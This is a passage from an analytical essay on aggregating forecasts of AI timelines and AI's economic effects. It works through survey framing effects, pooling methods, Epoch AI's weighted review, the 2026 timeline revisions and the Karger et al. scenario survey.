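In all three rounds, respondents predicted that full automation of labor would come later than high-level machine intelligence. But if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should come no later, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. It could even come slightly earlier, since the definition of full automation requires only machines that "could be built".

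| Round | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Each researcher got one of the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. The gap therefore looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked.

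Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or thought about adoption despite being told not to. If so, the two groups were in effect forecasting different events, and the gap isn't purely a framing effect.

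The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance within fixed periods. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
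| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents asked about tasks put a 50% chance of machines being able to do all of them 20 years away in one question format and 40 years away in the other. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published forecast of 2047 is already an average across both.

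### The merged curve

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and combined those to the two questions into one curve in three steps.

The first was to turn each person's three answers into a full curve, giving a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues had used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so can match any two of the answers but usually not all three. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the combined result.

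The second step was to aggregate the curves. Grace and colleagues had averaged the probabilities for each year, which is an equal-weight linear pool. The geometric mean of odds was not an option, because many people had answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers, but the result depended heavily on the cap. With caps at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly reproduced the linear pool. However, the survey had asked people about those levels, so it would be odd to distrust anything beyond them. Adamczewski settled on the median, with very low confidence that it was an improvement. The main reason was that the median gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

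The third step was to combine the answers to the two questions. Fewer people had answered the question about occupations, so Adamczewski resampled their answers to give both questions equal weight.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

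(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts the median for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The merged curve reaches 80% before either of the original curves does because it uses a median. In 2048, the task curve is just above 50% and the occupation curve is just below 20%. An equal-weight linear pool, which takes the mean, would give about 35% that year, while the merged curve gives 20%. In 2110, the linear pool would give 65%, but the merged curve has already passed 80%. Using the median instead of the mean therefore lowers the result by about 15 points in 2048 and raises it by about 15 points in 2110.

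It is unclear what event the merged curve forecasts. Adamczewski suggests describing it as the date when it will be feasible "to automate all tasks or occupations". Read literally, this requires only one of the two conditions, so it must be at least as likely as either one alone. But the original task curve gives a 50% chance by 2047, and the merged curve gives less than 20% by that year.

A linear pool of the two questions would at least give the probability of a definite event, one whose definition a coin toss decides, as in the earlier example of a question that didn't specify gross or net displacement. The median of the mixed answers doesn't have that meaning. The merged curve makes sense as a forecast only if both questions are about the same event and their wording distorts the answers in opposite directions by similar amounts. Otherwise it describes the middle of researchers' opinions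 when they are asked about complete automation in two ways.

Adamczewski's practical reason for merging the two results is that readers will remember one number, and if there are two they can pick the one they like. Of the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven reported at least one of the results. Six gave only the task result, and one gave both. Adamczewski also points out that Grace and colleagues had already merged the two answer formats, so anyone who objects to merging on principle should object to that as well.

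The second argument is weaker than it looks. The two formats describe the same event in the same words, so they clearly have the same target, but the questions about tasks and occupations may not. The merged curve is a reasonable one-line summary of opinion, particularly when reported with its spread (the middle half of the answers for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%). It is a poor input to a further pool, because nobody could say which other forecasts share its target.

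### Bounds from nested definitions

Sometimes one event can't happen unless another has happened. The definitions are then nested, and logic gives a bound without any pooling or weights. If A requires B, then for any date

P(A by that date) ≤ P(B by that date)

The stricter event cannot be more likely than the looser one to happen by a given date, so a forecast of either event's probability sets a bound on the other's.

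If we accept the survey's 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, the chance that they could do all office work by then is at least 50%, because office work is a subset of all tasks. Machines can't replace all workers before it is feasible, so the chance that they will have done so by 2047 is at most 50%. These are only bounds, but they require no assumptions about how firms will behave. The upper bound is particularly useful for employment forecasts, because the survey asked only about feasibility, but readers often take its dates as predictions of when jobs will end.

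Bounds can also expose contradictions. If every occupation consists of tasks, answers to the task question imply at least a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2047, but answers to the occupation question imply less than 20%. Someone who trusts the task answers should raise the occupation forecast by more than 30 points, and someone who trusts the occupation answers should lower the task forecast by about as much. Averaging the two forecasts to 35% matches neither set of answers and adds a third probability for the same event.

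One forecast can bound another only if both make the same assumptions. A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development can't be a floor for one that allows for a slowdown. Any error in the forecast used as a bound also carries over, so the 50% floor is only as accurate as the survey answers behind it.

### Epoch AI's pool of ten forecasts

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of transformative or general AI. "Transformative" usually means powerful enough to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, and "general" means roughly as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch AI averaged the weights. The review separated five explicit models from five judgments by individuals or groups.

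| Forecast | What it estimates | Weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | When developers can afford as much computation as nature needed to produce intelligence | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | When AI arrives, given past effort without success | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | When the economy next shifts to a new mode of growth | 0.16 | 8% |
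| Insights-based model | When researchers will have made enough discoveries | 0.03 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | When computers can simulate a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | AI that passes a hard Turing test against a highly able person | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | Artificial general intelligence | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 0.17 | 60% |
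| Holden Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines better at every task | 0.08 | 40% |

The linear pool of the models is

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 = 28.9%

The logarithmic pool gives odds of

(0.887^0.50) × (0.124^0.28) × (0.087^0.16) × (0.087^0.03) × (0.333^0.03) = 0.319

or a probability of 0.319/1.319 = 24.2%. The same calculations for the judgments give 57% under either rule. The judgments all lie between 40% and 63%, where the two rules nearly coincide, while some of the models' forecasts are close to zero.

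| Pool | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, linear, as published | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Models, logarithmic | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgments, linear | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgments, logarithmic | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Judgments, logarithmic, as published | 25% | 57% | 88% |

The published linear pool for 2050 is 27%, while recalculating it from the table gives 29%. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast and pooled the fitted curves, whose values can differ from those in the table. That would explain why the published pool is higher than the recalculated one in 2030 and 2100 but lower in 2050. The most heavily weighted model, biological anchors, rises from 8% in 2030 to 47% in 2050 and then flattens. A smooth curve with two parameters tends to be too low at such a bend and too high on either side. Rounding in the weights doesn't explain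 the gap, because using the averages of the eight staff members' individual weights, which are 0.52 for biological anchors, raises the recalculated pool to 30%.

The choice of weights matters far more than this discrepancy. Staff members' weights for biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. The models' linear pool for 2050 is 16% with the weights of the person who trusted biological anchors least and 41% with those of the person who trusted them most. For this date, that 25-point difference is larger than the 5-point difference from changing the aggregation method, although Epoch AI warned that the results were even more sensitive to the method than to the weights.

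Epoch AI averaged the models linearly because they start from different assumptions, and it treated each model's weight as the probability that the model's assumptions are right. It pooled the judgments with the geometric mean of odds because they were people's overall views after considering the evidence. These reasons match the usual arguments for the two methods. However, neither method corrects for differing definitions, and Epoch AI advised extra caution because of those differences.

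Whole brain emulation fits the linear pool badly because it is one possible route to transformative AI, not a rival theory of when AI will arrive by any route. Suppose machine learning had a 47% chance of succeeding by 2050 and emulation had an independent 25% chance. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. Any weighted average of the two would fall between 25% and 47%, even though a second route can't reduce the chance of success below the 47% from machine learning alone. The routes aren't really independent, and this forecast had a weight of only 0.03, so the error was small, but a large weight would have lowered the estimate substantially.

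Epoch AI didn't combine its two pools. Averaging 29% and 57% to get 43% would count some evidence twice, because the people who gave judgments may have already used the models. Cotra, for example, built the biological anchors model and later gave a personal forecast derived from it, so her work counts in both pools. An average would also hide the gap between the pools, which shows that people who knew the models still expected AI much earlier than the pooled models implied.

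### Converting between horizons

Epoch AI could compare forecasts for 2050 because it had a full curve for each, though it often had to fill in missing values. Many published forecasts give one probability for one period. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of full automation within ten years and another gives 15% within five. To compare them, an analyst might assume that the risk is the same every year, as long as the event hasn't yet happened. If the chance within T years is p, the chance within s years is then

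1 − (1 − p)^(s/T)

A 20% chance of automation within ten years leaves an 80% chance that it doesn't happen. If the yearly risk is constant, each half of the decade has a √0.8 = 89.4% chance of no automation, so the five-year probability is 10.6% and the yearly risk is about 2.2%. On this assumption, the second forecaster expects automation sooner than the first.

Constant risk suits AI less well than it suits events such as earthquakes, which can strike in any year without a visible build-up. AI developers add computing power and improve their methods over time, and some abilities have to come before others. If the yearly risk doubles every two years, the same 20% over ten years implies only 3.3% over the first five. The biological anchors forecast also puts less of the risk in the early years. Its 47% by 2050 would imply about 15% by 2030 if risk were constant from 2023, but its figure for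 2030 is 8%.

Over long periods, the implied risk can also fall. The task curve from the 2023 survey gives 50% by 2047, which would mean 92% by 2110 if the risk were constant, but the curve gives 80%. It averages the forecasts of people who expect early success and people who think the problem is very hard. If decades pass without success, the first group was wrong, and the remaining probability comes mostly from people who expected a long wait.

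Without an assumption about timing, a 20% chance within ten years implies only that the five-year chance is between 0% and 20%. An analyst who needs a narrower range should use the forecaster's own curve if one exists, and otherwise try both constant and rising risk. In this example, the second forecaster's 15% is higher than the five-year figure under either constant risk (10.6%) or rising risk (3.3%), so the second forecaster expects automation sooner in both cases. If the second forecaster had given 7%, the result would have depended on which assumption the analyst used.

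### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts in Epoch AI's review are now out of date. Its Metaculus figure dates from 11 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about 14 months apart, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Samotsvety's 2023 forecasts were also considerably earlier than its 2022 forecasts.

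The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shows how much one group's forecasts can change within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

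Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

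Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November, even with their most aggressive model.

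Others revised their dates in the same month. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering after the METR report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. There are also many sceptics. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, many of the new forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

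The 2047 and 2027 forecasts shouldn't be treated as a current disagreement, because the researchers answered in October 2023 and nobody knows what they would have answered after the METR report. The forecasts also concern different events. The survey asked about every task, and a superhuman AI researcher may be unable to wire a house. The definitions are roughly nested, however, since machines that do every task better than people would also beat top experts at virtually all tasks. To be consistent, each AI Futures author must therefore give the survey's event a chance before 2028 no higher than their own figure, which is between 35% and 65%, but we can't tell from the forecast how much lower it should be.

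The new figures also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose an author gives the milestone a 50% chance before 2028 on that assumption, sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would rule out reaching it by then. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. An analyst has to make this adjustment before pooling the new forecasts with older, unconditional ones.

More recent expert surveys need the same care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave a median date of 2050 for one long-range question, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Both dates assume that the event occurs, so their closeness to the AI Impacts date for tasks does not confirm it. Superforecasters put the chance of the event occurring at 80%, so their chance of it occurring by 2047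 is 40% (half of 80%), compared with 50% in the AI Impacts survey.

### When to drop an old forecast

If a forecaster has published an update, the update should replace the earlier forecast. A combined forecast should therefore include the AI Futures Project's November forecast but not its August one. The group already had the August evidence in November, so averaging the two would give that evidence extra weight and dilute whatever the group had learned since. A reader who thinks the group overreacted to METR should give the group less weight, or explicitly adjust its November forecast, instead of bringing back the one it has abandoned.

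Old forecasts without updates are harder. One mechanical correction is to remove the probability assigned to years that have already passed. The 2023 task curve puts roughly 8% before the end of 2026, and machines plainly can't yet do every task. Removing that 8% changes the chance by 2047 from 50% to

(50 − 8)/(100 − 8) = 46%

The correction is valid, but it accounts only for the fact that the event hasn't happened, not for how much closer AI has come. Here it makes the forecast slightly later, while people who followed the evidence were moving theirs earlier by years.

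The forecaster's shorter-range predictions are a better guide. The 2023 respondents expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, within three years, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). This is strong evidence that the respondents underestimated progress in reasoning, which many of the tasks in their longer-range forecast require. It doesn't show that the date for every task is equally wrong, since wiring houses and proving theorems are different problems.

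The error seems to have been widespread. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to expect that other forecasts made around the same time also give dates that are too late. It doesn't justify moving every date by a fixed number of years, because 18 months is a short record and a single acceleration may explain most of the misses.

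How much to down-weight an old forecast depends on what it relies on. A 2022 judgment about how fast language models would improve has lost most of its value, because the improvement has since been observed. An estimate of how long robots will take to become cheap may have lost less. Forecasting models have an advantage over survey answers because anyone can rerun them with new data. The biological anchors model can take current computing costs, and the semi-informative priors can take the latest research spending and the additional years without success. A model with an outdated output is still worth keeping, because its method could still produce a current forecast.

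A forecast made today should give the 2023 survey's dates almost no weight whenever a comparable newer forecast exists, but few newer forecasts cover the survey's exact event. The 2026 revisions concern AI research and expert work, so they can set an upper limit on the chance of full automation by a given date but can't provide a new median. An analyst who needs a median could report 2047 as the 2023 survey's date and explain that later evidence points to an earlier one, or could ask forecasters the question again.

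## A survey that put the same questions to everyone

Most of the conversions so far needed an assumption that the original forecaster never made, such as a date for Goldman Sachs's 15% productivity gain. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the target quantities before collecting forecasts. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast the same US statistics for 2030 and 2050, saw the same historical data and had the same rules for settling each question.

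### Three scenarios for AI

For each statistic, respondents gave one unconditional forecast and three conditional forecasts, which assumed slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

- Slow: AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
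- Moderate: AI can handle almost all software jobs of up to five days, and robo-taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid: AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can work in any home or factory.

Respondents also estimated the probability that a panel of experts, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Economists on average gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%.

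### The forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecast, first unconditional and then under rapid progress. Growth is the average annual growth rate of real GDP over the five years before the date. Labor-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
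|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 3.3% | 2.5%, 3.5% | 61.0%, 59.1% | 58.3%, 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, 3.7% | 3.0%, 5.3% | 61.1%, 60.0% | 60.0%, 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 3.7% | 2.5%, 4.0% | 62.0%, 59.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4%, 3.5% | 2.8%, 4.5% | 62.0%, 60.6% | 60.0%, 57.7% |

The groups' unconditional growth forecasts for 2030 are almost identical. The economists forecast 2.5%, which is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. The groups differ most about growth in 2050 under rapid progress, where AI experts expect 5.3% and economists 3.5%. Even 3.5% would be unusual. Karger and colleagues note that the last ten-year period in which the US economy grew faster was 1992 to 2001.

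Economists expect unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progresses rapidly. Even with rapid progress, the typical economist gave only about a 10% chance that unemployment would exceed 9.9%, which is roughly the bottom of the range Amodei warned about.

Economists expect total factor productivity to grow 2.0% a year by 2030 under rapid progress and 1.0% under slow progress. That one-percentage-point gap is larger than any of the five central model-based estimates pooled earlier, although those estimates compare a world with AI to one without it.

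### Combining answers within a group

For growth, participation and a few other statistics, respondents gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, both unconditionally and under rapid progress. Each headline figure is the median of a group's answers for one quantile, so the group's 10% quantile is the median of its members' 10% quantiles. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub switched to the same method in July 2020. The economists' medians are weighted to make the sample resemble everyone invited.

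Karger and colleagues also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, which gives a linear pool. They prefer the medians as forecasts and use the pool to show disagreement. The table compares the two methods' 80% ranges for economists.

| Forecast | Medians of quantiles | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030, unconditional | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
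| Growth in 2030, rapid progress | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 45.5% to 61.0% | Below 45% to 64.7% |

The pooled forecast gives about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050 under rapid progress, a possibility that the median forecast of 55% does not show.

The forecasters also fell into two camps, which the medians don't show. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in 2030 under rapid progress had a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050 in the same scenario, while the other economists' median was 58%. Among superforecasters, the corresponding medians were 30% and 59%. The 30% is rough because only ten superforecasters were in the high-growth camp, but the median of 54.6% for all superforecasters still describes that camp poorly. The camps seem to hold rival hypotheses about what very capable AI would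 do, and a linear pool worked better in the simulated epidemics when forecasts reflected such hypotheses.

### The 10 million lost jobs

The survey's best-known number is that rapid progress would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050. No respondent forecast it directly. Karger and colleagues derived it from economists' median forecasts of participation in 2050, which were 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. They applied the gap of 4.2 percentage points to a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over:

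0.042 × 270 million ≈ 11 million

They rounded this down to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise.

The result counts people missing from the labor force. It includes someone who retires early because AI has made them rich, but not someone who loses a job and keeps looking for another. A rough estimate of employment also needs the unemployment forecasts for 2050, which are 5% under slow progress and 6% under rapid. Employment would then be 56.2% of adults in the slow scenario and 51.7% in the rapid one, a difference of about 12 million people. This is a net figure, so it can't be averaged with Goldman Sachs's gross displacement of 15 million or McKinsey's 11 million changes of occupation.

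The scenario a forecast assumes matters even more. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their unconditional forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, only 0.9 points (about 2.4 million people) below their forecast for the slow scenario.

The choice of baseline is also debatable. Karger and colleagues treat the slow scenario as showing what would happen without much effect from AI. But even in that scenario, economists expect workers to use generative AI for 25% of their hours by 2050, compared with about 3% in 2024, so the baseline probably already includes some of AI's effect. The Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation of about 62.1% in the late 2040s. The rapid scenario has 19 million fewer people in the labor force than that projection implies, but part of the difference comes from the economists' more pessimistic view of factors other than AI.

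### From three scenarios to one forecast

Conditional forecasts can be combined by weighting each one by the probability of its condition. This is a linear pool whose weights are the scenario probabilities. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. With their average probabilities, that gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%

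which matches the unconditional forecast they gave directly. The calculation also helps explain why economists see a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress and still expect growth close to its recent rate. They think moderate progress would add only 0.6 points to growth compared with slow progress. In their written explanations they most often cited slow adoption, with electricity and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips.

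The same weights work for the probability of an event. Suppose a forecaster who shares these scenario probabilities gives growth above 5% a chance of 1% under slow progress, 5% under moderate and 25% under rapid. The overall chance is

0.386 × 1% + 0.474 × 5% + 0.140 × 25% = 6.3%

More than half of that comes from a scenario with a 14% chance of happening.

The rule holds for means and probabilities but not for medians, so the close match for growth is partly luck. If growth has an 80% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 7%, the mean is 3% but the median is 2%. Raising the 7% to 30% would leave the median at 2%. A median unconditional forecast can therefore look normal even if the forecaster sees a substantial chance of economic upheaval.

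The rule can also be used to check consistency, because an unconditional forecast should lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones. The researchers asked experts and superforecasters who failed this check to review their answers, and dropped those that stayed inconsistent. They didn't ask the public to do the same, and the main growth results use only 261 of the 401 public respondents. An analyst who collects conditional forecasts from non-specialists should expect similar losses.

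### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Two people can expect different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Researchers can distinguish these disagreements by asking each person for the probability of each scenario and a forecast conditional on it.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, consider two scenarios, rapid and slower AI progress. Suppose first that both expect growth of 6% under rapid progress and 2% under slower progress, but Ann gives rapid progress a 50% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Ann then expects growth of 4.0% overall and Ben expects 2.4%. The variance of those two forecasts is 0.64, and all of it comes from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

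Now suppose Ann and Ben both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% otherwise, but under rapid progress Ann expects 8% and Ben 4%. Under rapid progress, the variance of their forecasts is 4. Weighted by the scenario's probability, it contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, all of which comes from their disagreement about effects.

Karger and colleagues did this for whole distributions. Their method amounts to picking a forecaster at random, picking a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and then drawing an outcome from that forecaster's distribution for the scenario. The variance of the outcome has the same parts as in the example, plus a part from forecasters' own uncertainty, including their uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The table shows each part's share of the variance for economists.

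| Forecast | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | Disagreement about scenario probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Almost none of the rest comes from different views on the pace of AI. A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% by 2030, while the others expected 2.2%, and the two groups' answers overlapped heavily.

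The method slightly favours this result. Respondents gave quantiles only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so the analysis had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists' probabilities for slow progress runs from 17% to 60%, but they expect growth to differ by only 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios. A rough calculation puts the misclassified disagreement at under 2% of the total variance.

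A larger problem is that the method can't separate disagreement about AI's effects from disagreement about immigration, retirement and tariffs. About two thirds of economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 arises in the merged slow and moderate scenario, as does about four fifths of their disagreement about participation in 2050. The evidence supports the claim that economists disagree mainly about the economy at a given level of AI, which is weaker than Karger and colleagues' claim that the disagreement comes mainly from beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

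### The opposing view

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In this view, forecasters differ mainly on how fast AI will improve, and much less on how quickly firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace human services.

The two conclusions concern different groups. Cunningham includes forecasts such as an extra 2.8 percentage points of annual growth from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. This is far above what most surveyed economists expect, even under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack people with the most extreme views about AI. They also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few very high forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap is sensible for describing a group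 of economists, but it limits the influence of the people Cunningham's argument is mostly about.

The scenario descriptions could also hide disagreement about AI. The rapid-progress scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another AI far beyond it. If they then forecast different growth, the method counts the difference as disagreement about AI's effects. Each scenario also combines software with robots. Karger and colleagues think the resulting error is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. But that doesn't show how large the departures were, and an economy with superhuman software and clumsy robots could affect jobs very differently from the one described.

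Both sides could therefore be right. Different expectations about the pace of AI can't explain much of the disagreement among economists who expect even rapid progress to add about a percentage point to growth, but they could explain most of the disagreement between those economists and someone who expects AI to do nearly all work within a few years.

### Who answered and what they saw

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 of them, or about 2.5%, are in the final sample. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their responses by experience and region.

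Weighting lowers economists' median participation forecast for 2050 considerably, from 58% to 55% under rapid progress and from 60% to 58.3% unconditionally. Much of the drop in the headline rapid-progress scenario therefore depends on giving extra weight to the fairly few experienced and North American economists who answered. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a strong interest in AI.

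The sampling error is also large. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% median runs from 50% to 59%. With the slow scenario held at 59.2%, the gap of 10 million could be as small as half a million or as large as 25 million. The uncertainty about the gap may be smaller than this, since the same economists answered both questions and some of their errors would cancel.

Giving everyone the same questionnaire can also lead them to make the same errors. The interface displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Before giving scenario probabilities, respondents read that an earlier panel of 361 experts had on average expected 22.3% of panelists to choose rapid progress. Economists then gave rapid progress a 14% probability, so the figure doesn't seem to have kept their answers low, but it could have reduced the spread. Such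 influence is harder to detect than the framing effect in the AI Impacts survey, because everyone in this survey saw the same wording.

The scenarios also define the conditions for 2050 much less precisely than those for 2030, because they describe what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following 20 years. One respondent might assume that slow progress stays slow, while another expects AI to catch up by 2040. This imprecision may be one reason why economists disagree much more about participation in 2050 than in 2030.

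### Progress since the survey

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, as the main survey was ending. LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month.

| Economists' median forecast | Main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
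| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth in 2030, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55% | 55% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely but expected it to have similar effects. Karger and colleagues see this as early evidence that people are starting to expect faster progress, though the two samples also differ. The two surveys shouldn't count as independent sources in a pool, because they share questions, some researchers and much of their recruitment method.

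Later waves of LEAP support the same conclusion. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, members raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did. In the spring wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the wave closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the wave began.

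In November 2026 the AI Futures Project also brought forward its dates for superhuman AI, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* described earlier, so the 14% for rapid progress is probably out of date. Because the survey collected conditional forecasts, an analyst can replace the probabilities and keep the rest. Suppose the chances are now 10% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid. Economists' forecasts then combine to

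0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 3.3 = 2.9%

for growth in 2030, compared with 2.5% using the original probabilities. The same change lowers participation in 2050 from 57.6% to 56.2%. Even a large shift in beliefs about AI progress has a modest effect, because these economists expect rapid progress to change the economy only moderately.

Someone who finds 2.9% too low therefore has reason to question the conditional forecasts, since even certainty of rapid progress would raise the figure only to 3.3%. Those forecasts could also be out of date. They closely match LEAP's, so two groups of economists gave similar forecasts in early 2026, but both answered before most of that year's advances in AI.

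## Selecting sources and reporting ranges

Analysts who can't survey forecasters themselves have to choose among published forecasts. That selection can change the combined figure more than the choice of pooling formula does. It is also harder for readers to check, because they rarely see which forecasts the analyst left out.

### Two collections of forecasts

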